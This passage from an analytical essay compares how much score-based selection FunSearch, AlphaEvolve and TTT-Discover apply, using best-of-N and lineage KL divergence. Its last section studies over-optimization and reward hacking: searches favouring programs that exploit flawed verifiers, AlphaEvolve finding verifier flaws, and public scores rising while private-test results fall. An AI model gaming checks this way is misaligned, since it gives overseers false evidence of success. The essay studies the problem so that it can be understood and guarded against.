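| AlphaEvolve: autocorrelation bound below 1.50992 | unknown | unknown | 350 to 2,800 (D) | 100 to 1,000 s (D) | 10 to 780 CPU-hours (D) |
| AlphaEvolve: 593 spheres, 26 circles | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| AlphaEvolve: Gemini training kernel | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown | "days" of experiments (P) |
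| AlphaEvolve: encryption kernels | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown | 2,400 to 7,200 chip-hours at most (D) |

FunSearch found a set of 754 code words, beating the previous record of 748. Each word has four letters, drawn from an alphabet of 11 letters arranged in a circle. A noisy channel can turn any letter into one of its neighbours, and the aim is to find the largest set in which a receiver could never confuse two words. Romera-Paredes and colleagues publish the program and its time limit, but no sample count or success rate. AlphaEvolve's kernel result is a rule for dividing up the matrix multiplications used to train Gemini, which made them 23 per cent faster on average. Novikov and colleagues write that a few days of automated experiments replaced several months of engineering work.

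The criterion for success is stricter in some rows than in others. A bin packing run succeeded if it beat best fit, which every run did. A run on I(15,10) succeeded only if it found all 3,003 words, but all five runs beat the old bound on the growth rate of cap sets. If beating that bound had counted as success, all five runs would have succeeded, and a success would have taken at most one run of about two million samples instead of five million.

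### Selection as best-of-N

The counts can go on a common scale if we ask how far choosing by score shifts the outcome away from what the language model would produce unselected. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)},$$

where $Q(x)$ is the probability of output $x$ without selection and $P(x)$ its probability with selection. The divergence is zero if selection makes no difference. Keeping only the better half of a model's outputs gives ln 2, which is one bit.

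For the best of N samples from one unchanged prompt, the standard formula is

$$\mathrm{KL}=\ln N-\frac{N-1}{N}.$$

The formula comes from ranking all possible outputs from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). An unselected output is equally likely to have any rank, while the best of N has rank $u$ with probability density $Nu^{N-1}$. The formula is the average logarithm of that density. For N = 10 it gives 1.40, or 2.0 bits after dividing by ln 2. The best of 10 is in the top tenth of outputs 65 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for a single output. For large N, each doubling of the number of samples adds one bit.

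Treating every sample as an independent draw from one prompt gives these figures:

| Case | N | Selection |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cap set, one run | 1 million | 18.5 bits |
| Cap set, one success | 35 million | 23.6 bits |
| I(15,10), one success | 5 million | 20.8 bits |
| AlphaEvolve, low estimate for one run | 1,000 | 8.5 bits |
| AlphaEvolve, high estimate for one run | 10,000 | 11.8 bits |

Bits are a logarithmic measure, so uncertainty about the counts has little effect on the result. Estimates of the samples needed for one cap set success range from 7 million to 225 million, but in bits the range is only 21 to 26. Large differences in cost also look small in bits. Counting all the runs needed for one success, instead of a single run, multiplies the cost by 35 but adds only about five bits.

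The formula assumes that no two outputs have the same score and that the model is very unlikely to produce the same output twice. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that without these conditions the formula gives only an upper limit. In its example, a model has two equally likely answers, one good and one bad. Choosing the best of N makes the good answer almost certain, but this is at most one bit of selection, because the good answer already had a probability of one half. For 35 million samples, the formula would still give 23.6 bits. Ties are common in the cap set search, because the score is a whole number and many different programs produce sets of the same size.

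The KL divergence also depends on the order of $P$ and $Q$. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024), a paper on the same kind of selection, lists bounds for several other measures of distance and gives $N-1-\ln N$ for the KL divergence with $P$ and $Q$ swapped. For 35 million samples, that is about 35 million nats (the unit of the first formula), compared with 16 in the original order. The swapped version is so large because it averages over the model's ordinary outputs, nearly all of which best-of-N would almost never return.

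Drawing more samples from the same prompt also has rapidly diminishing returns. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves that $K$ nats of selection can raise average quality by at most $\sqrt{2K}$ standard deviations if the quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution. The limit is 4.1 standard deviations for the best of 10,000 samples and 5.7 for the best of 35 million, so 3,500 times as many samples raise the limit by only 41 per cent. If FunSearch and AlphaEvolve could only draw from their starting prompts, generating more programs would often improve the results too little to justify the extra computation.

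### Repeated selection along a lineage

In both systems, later samples start from something better than the original program. A combination lock shows how many tries this can save. A lock with 15 dials of 400 positions each has 400<sup>15</sup> combinations, or about 10<sup>39</sup>. If each dial clicks in the right position, a thief can set the dials one at a time and needs at most 6,000 tries. An evaluator that gives partial credit provides similar feedback.

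The same arithmetic applies to a program's lineage. Suppose a search generates 400 modifications of the starting program, keeps the best one, generates 400 modifications of that, and continues for 15 steps, using 6,000 samples in total. Choosing the best of 400 gives 7.2 bits, so 15 such choices give 108 bits along the lineage. A single choice of the best of 6,000 gives only 11.1 bits. A single choice would need about 10<sup>33</sup> samples to give 108 bits.

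We can add the steps because of the chain rule for KL divergence. Let $x_1,\dots,x_k$ be the programs in the lineage. Let $Q$ be the process that makes a random modification at each step and $P$ the process that picks the best of several. Then

$$D(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbb{E}_P\Big[D\big(P(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\,\big\|\,Q(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\big)\Big].$$

Each term compares the two processes at one step, starting from the same earlier programs. Aouad and colleagues use this rule in their proof, but their two processes differ only in the final choice of an answer, so the sum has one nonzero term. In the 15-step example, every step contributes 7.2 bits.

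The total depends on how the search divides its samples:

| How the search uses 6,000 samples | Selection along the lineage |
|---|---:|
| 1 choice of the best of 6,000 | 11 bits |
| 5 choices of the best of 1,200 | 44 bits |
| 15 choices of the best of 400 | 108 bits |
| 60 choices of the best of 100 | 313 bits |

We can therefore infer very little about selection from a sample count unless we also know how often the search built on its own results. A similar effect occurs in ordinary text generation. Blockwise best-of-N chooses the best of several continuations after each block of text instead of waiting for complete answers. According to Beirami and colleagues, it generally reaches a similar balance between score and divergence with a tenth as many samples as choosing among complete answers.

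The 108 bits are not an estimate for AlphaEvolve, because the 400 samples per step are invented. The 15 steps do match the 15 mutations that Novikov's group reports for its matrix multiplication program. In the logged mathematical runs that Pelleriti and colleagues collected, about one program in 17 belonged to the final lineage. Choosing the best of 17 programs 15 times would give 41 bits from only 255 samples. That is more than the 23.6 bits that the single-choice formula gives for the cap set's 35 million samples.

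The real search also doesn't choose the best of a fixed group at each step. AlphaEvolve sometimes builds on unusual programs with lower scores. Any of the 15 mutations that survived without improving the score would add little or nothing to the total. Different chains of edits can end in the same program, so the selection needed to produce that program may be less than the total along one chain.

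FunSearch also selects repeatedly. A run of a million samples uses 250,000 prompts, each containing earlier programs that FunSearch picked largely by score. Nobody has published the length of the lineage behind the 512-point cap set. If that lineage had 100 steps, each the best of 100 samples, it would involve 522 bits of selection but only 10,000 of the run's samples. The 23.6 bits in the earlier table therefore isn't a usable estimate for FunSearch either.

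Measuring the KL divergence of both systems exactly and comparing the results wouldn't help either. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, compared best-of-N with reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself in many small steps. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence for a similar improvement. They attribute this to each update starting from the result of the last one, whereas best-of-N always stays close to the original model. Some changes, such as a new style of variable names, can also increase the divergence without affecting the score. They conclude that KL divergence is useful for tracking one method but shouldn't be used to compare how much different methods optimize.

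### Selection outside the sample count

An evolved search program also selects among the objects it tries. If it tries a million objects and returns the best, the best-of-N formula gives 18.5 bits for that program. A thousand such programs try a billion objects in total, which gives 28.5 bits, more than the single-choice figure for the cap set. The true amount could be much higher or lower because the objects are not independent draws.

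People also narrow the search by the choices they make. The symmetric skeleton for I(15,10), for example, greatly reduced the number of candidates before the model wrote any code. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve always performed much better when the person using it was an expert on the problem. They also got better at writing prompts with practice. Their earlier, less successful prompts were part of the effort behind the later results but aren't included in a count for the final run.

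A well-chosen score can reward more of the small steps toward a solution. For the problem of arranging cylinders so that they all touch, Georgiev's group used a score based on the distances between the cylinders rather than a count of touching pairs, which made the search faster and more successful. Moving two cylinders closer together doesn't change the count until they touch, but it improves a distance-based score right away. The search can therefore make many more useful choices with the same number of samples.

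The AlphaEvolve white paper reports new records on about a fifth of more than 50 mathematical problems. If all the problems had the same budget, counting the searches that set no record would multiply the samples per record by about five. Many of those searches matched a known result that may already be the best possible, so they are not failures in the same sense as the 136 unsuccessful cap set runs. Georgiev and colleagues describe every problem they tried, including some they attempted only briefly, which makes it easier to see how much the choice of problems matters.

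The count also leaves out the model's own ability. If Codey had a one-in-a-million chance of writing a certain program and Gemini had a one-in-a-thousand chance, selecting that program would take about 20 bits with Codey and about 10 with Gemini. The KL divergence is measured from a particular model's unselected output, so figures for different models have different starting points. In FunSearch's random-mutation control, more than 50 million random edits did not produce the set that Codey produced within about two million samples, which shows how much the starting point can matter.

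### Fewer samples, longer evaluations

An AlphaEvolve run used at most 10,000 samples, at least 500 times fewer than FunSearch's five million for I(15,10) and at least 3,500 times fewer than its 35 million for the cap set. The comparison favours AlphaEvolve because its figure covers one run and leaves out any failed ones. If only one AlphaEvolve run in ten succeeded, the reduction from I(15,10) could be as small as 50 times. No published experiment has measured both systems on the same problem.

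Meanwhile, evaluations became much longer. AlphaEvolve can use about 100 hours of processor time to evaluate one program, 300 times FunSearch's maximum of 20 minutes. FunSearch's I(15,10) search had at most 14 seconds per program on average, and AlphaEvolve's maximum is about 26,000 times that.

An AlphaEvolve run with 10,000 samples would use as many hours on evaluation as an I(15,10) success if the average program took just under two hours. With 1,000 samples, the average would have to be 19 hours. The average in the earlier illustration of an evaluation cascade was 4.4 hours, which is between these two figures. So it is quite possible that AlphaEvolve used as many hours of computing per discovery as FunSearch, or more, even though it generated far fewer programs.

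The evidence is mixed on whether better proposals explain the fall in the number of samples. A stronger model can understand a description of the problem, change several parts of a program at once and use methods from the research literature. For example, with hints from a paper, AlphaEvolve reproduced a complicated Nikodym construction without any search inside the evolved programs. EoH's results on bin packing suggest that more informative prompts can reduce the number of samples even with a fairly weak model.

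The cap set tests by Ellenberg's group are evidence that newer models alone don't explain the drop from millions of samples to thousands. The tests combined FunSearch's format with newer models, including Gemini 2.0 Flash, and probably used about as many samples per run as AlphaEvolve. If newer models were enough, at least some of these runs should have come close to 512 points, but none did. The tests don't rule out a large benefit from a stronger model with a better prompt, though, because their prompts contained little information and they didn't include Gemini 2.0 Pro.

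Georgiev and colleagues provide more direct evidence that search inside the evaluator is important. They report much better results when they asked AlphaEvolve for programs that search for a construction than when they asked for the construction directly. Both sets of results came from AlphaEvolve, so the change from Codey to Gemini can't explain the difference.

Both explanations are probably correct, and they reinforce each other. A weak model might write a poor search program that wastes 100 hours of computing. A strong model couldn't use those hours if it could only write a short priority function. I can only guess how much each contributes, because both changed between FunSearch and AlphaEvolve.

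Researchers could separate them by running an older and a newer model on the eight-dimensional cap set problem, each with and without permission to write search programs. They would record the samples, inner candidates and computing time each run needed to reach 496 points, the old record, and then 512. They would also need to check whether the newer model had memorized solutions. Until someone runs this test, the evidence supports the claim that AlphaEvolve needs fewer samples from the language model, but not that it needs less selection.

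### Training on the same scores

Selection by score can also change the model's weights instead of its prompts. TTT-Discover, described in *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026), does this with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. In each of 50 rounds, it generates 512 samples, scores them and updates the model, for a total of 25,600 samples. A run costs about $500, or two cents per sample, which is roughly 30 to 50 times the estimated price of a FunSearch sample. Much of the difference comes from the length of the answers, which average about 16,000 tokens, including reasoning.

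Ordinary reinforcement learning tries to raise the average score, but a discovery needs only one very good result. TTT-Discover therefore gives a sample with score $R$ a weight of

$$w=\frac{e^{\beta R}}{\mathbb{E}[e^{\beta R}]}.$$

When $\beta$ is small, all samples have similar weights, and as it grows, nearly all the weight goes to the best ones, as in best-of-N. A sample that scores $2/\beta$ higher than another gets about 7.4 times the weight. The system adjusts $\beta$ to limit the KL divergence of each update. It also reuses good earlier solutions as starting points, so it combines training with repeated selection like AlphaEvolve's.

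Erdős's minimum overlap problem is to divide the numbers from 1 to 2n into two equal groups so that the most frequent difference between a number in one group and a number in the other occurs as few times as possible. The best human bound was 0.380927, and lower is better. AlphaEvolve reached 0.380924 and TTT-Discover reached 0.380876, so TTT-Discover's improvement on the human bound was roughly 17 times AlphaEvolve's. TTT-Discover used 25,600 samples, more than the "thousands" that DeepMind gives for AlphaEvolve. But DeepMind hasn't published AlphaEvolve's count for this problem, so these figures don't show which method is more efficient.

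Yuksekgonul and colleagues also gave best-of-N and OpenEvolve the same model and 25,600 samples each, so the sample counts are directly comparable. However, OpenEvolve's prompts grew so long that the model ran out of space before finishing many answers, which weakens that comparison. The best-of-N formula gives 13.2 bits for 25,600 samples, but it applies only when the model and prompt stay fixed. With training, each of the 50 updates moves the model further from its starting point, so 25,600 samples can again produce much more selection than picking the best of them once would.

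### Sample budgets and flaws in the evaluator

Selecting harder by an imperfect score can make results worse. This is called over-optimization, and Gao and colleagues measured it by training small models to imitate the judgements of a larger one. They treated the larger model's score as the true quality and used a small model's score to choose the best of up to 60,000 answers. True quality first rose and then fell, following the formula

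$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}},$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the small model and its training data. Quality peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. If it peaked at the best of 150, for example, the formula would put the return to the starting level at the best of about 25 million. That is far beyond the range that Gao's group tested, so it is only an illustration of how slowly the damage can grow with the number of samples.

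Over-optimization requires a gap between the score and the goal, so it doesn't apply directly to the cap set search. That search's evaluator counts the points in a legal set exactly, so a higher score always means a larger set, however many samples the search uses. For bin packing, the gap is between the training data and other data that users might want to pack, and for a data-centre scheduling rule, it is between a simulator and real machines. Novikov's group tested its scheduling rule on more recent data that the search had not used, then measured the effect in Google's data centres.

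Measurement noise creates a milder version of the problem. Suppose the measured speed of a kernel is its true speed plus random noise, both normally distributed. Gao and colleagues show that the expected true gain is the measured gain multiplied by

$$\frac{\text{variance of true quality}}{\text{variance of true quality}+\text{variance of noise}}.$$

If the variance in true speed between programs equals the variance in timing error, half of the apparent improvement is real. Choosing from more programs still improves the winner's true speed on average, but it also increases the overestimate. The team can easily correct this by timing the winning program again, which gives an unbiased figure.

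When people learn the score from data, the amount of data limits how much selection is useful. Aouad and colleagues show that, if every comparison is relevant to the task, a score learned from $M$ comparisons between pairs of answers can't raise true quality by more than about $\sqrt{2\ln(1+2M)}$ standard deviations, however hard a system selects. With the 300,000 comparisons in their largest experiment, the limit is 5.2 standard deviations, and best-of-N has enough KL divergence to reach it at about 1.6 million samples. Doubling the data supports about one more bit of selection, the same amount that doubling the samples adds. Their formula closely fitted experiments with three sizes of model. It may be a useful warning for evolutionary searches that use a language model as a judge, but it doesn't limit a search with an exact mathematical checker.

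A program can also pass a test without being correct. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied this problem in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, which looks at systems that generate programs until one passes a set of tests. Suppose one sample in ten million sets a genuine record and one in a million only appears to because of a flaw in the checker. About 91 per cent of the apparent records will be false, whether the team draws ten million samples or ten billion. Drawing more samples raises the chance of finding a program that passes, but not the chance that a passing program is correct.

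Weaker models produced more of these false passes on two standard sets of programming problems. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reports the same pattern on stricter versions of both sets and on a collection of contest problems. Stroebl's group found that the best number of attempts was often below 10 when wrong answers were penalized. A better model could therefore make a search more reliable as well as shorter. However, these models weren't evolving programs against a score. A stronger model may also be better at finding flaws in a verifier once the search starts to reward programs that exploit them. AlphaEvolve found such flaws in several verifiers.

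A small sample budget offers some protection against exploited flaws when the prompt stays the same. If one sample in a million exploits a flaw, there is about a 0.5 per cent chance that this happens in 5,000 samples, but it is almost certain to happen in 35 million. Repeated selection can remove this protection. Suppose exploiting a flaw takes three edits, each with a one-in-400 chance. A single sample has a one-in-64-million chance of making all three. But if each edit raises the score, the search can find them one at a time, in about 1,200 samples on average.

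Even with budgets of about 100 programs, evolutionary searches can favour programs that do worse on unseen tests. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored programs from 30 combinations of a search run and a programming-contest problem, using private tests that had played no part in the searches. For two of the four systems, higher public scores came with worse private results on at least 30 per cent of the problems. On one problem, OpenEvolve's and ShinkaEvolve's programs both improved their public scores, but on the private tests OpenEvolve's gained 1,606 rating points while ShinkaEvolve's lost 1,610.
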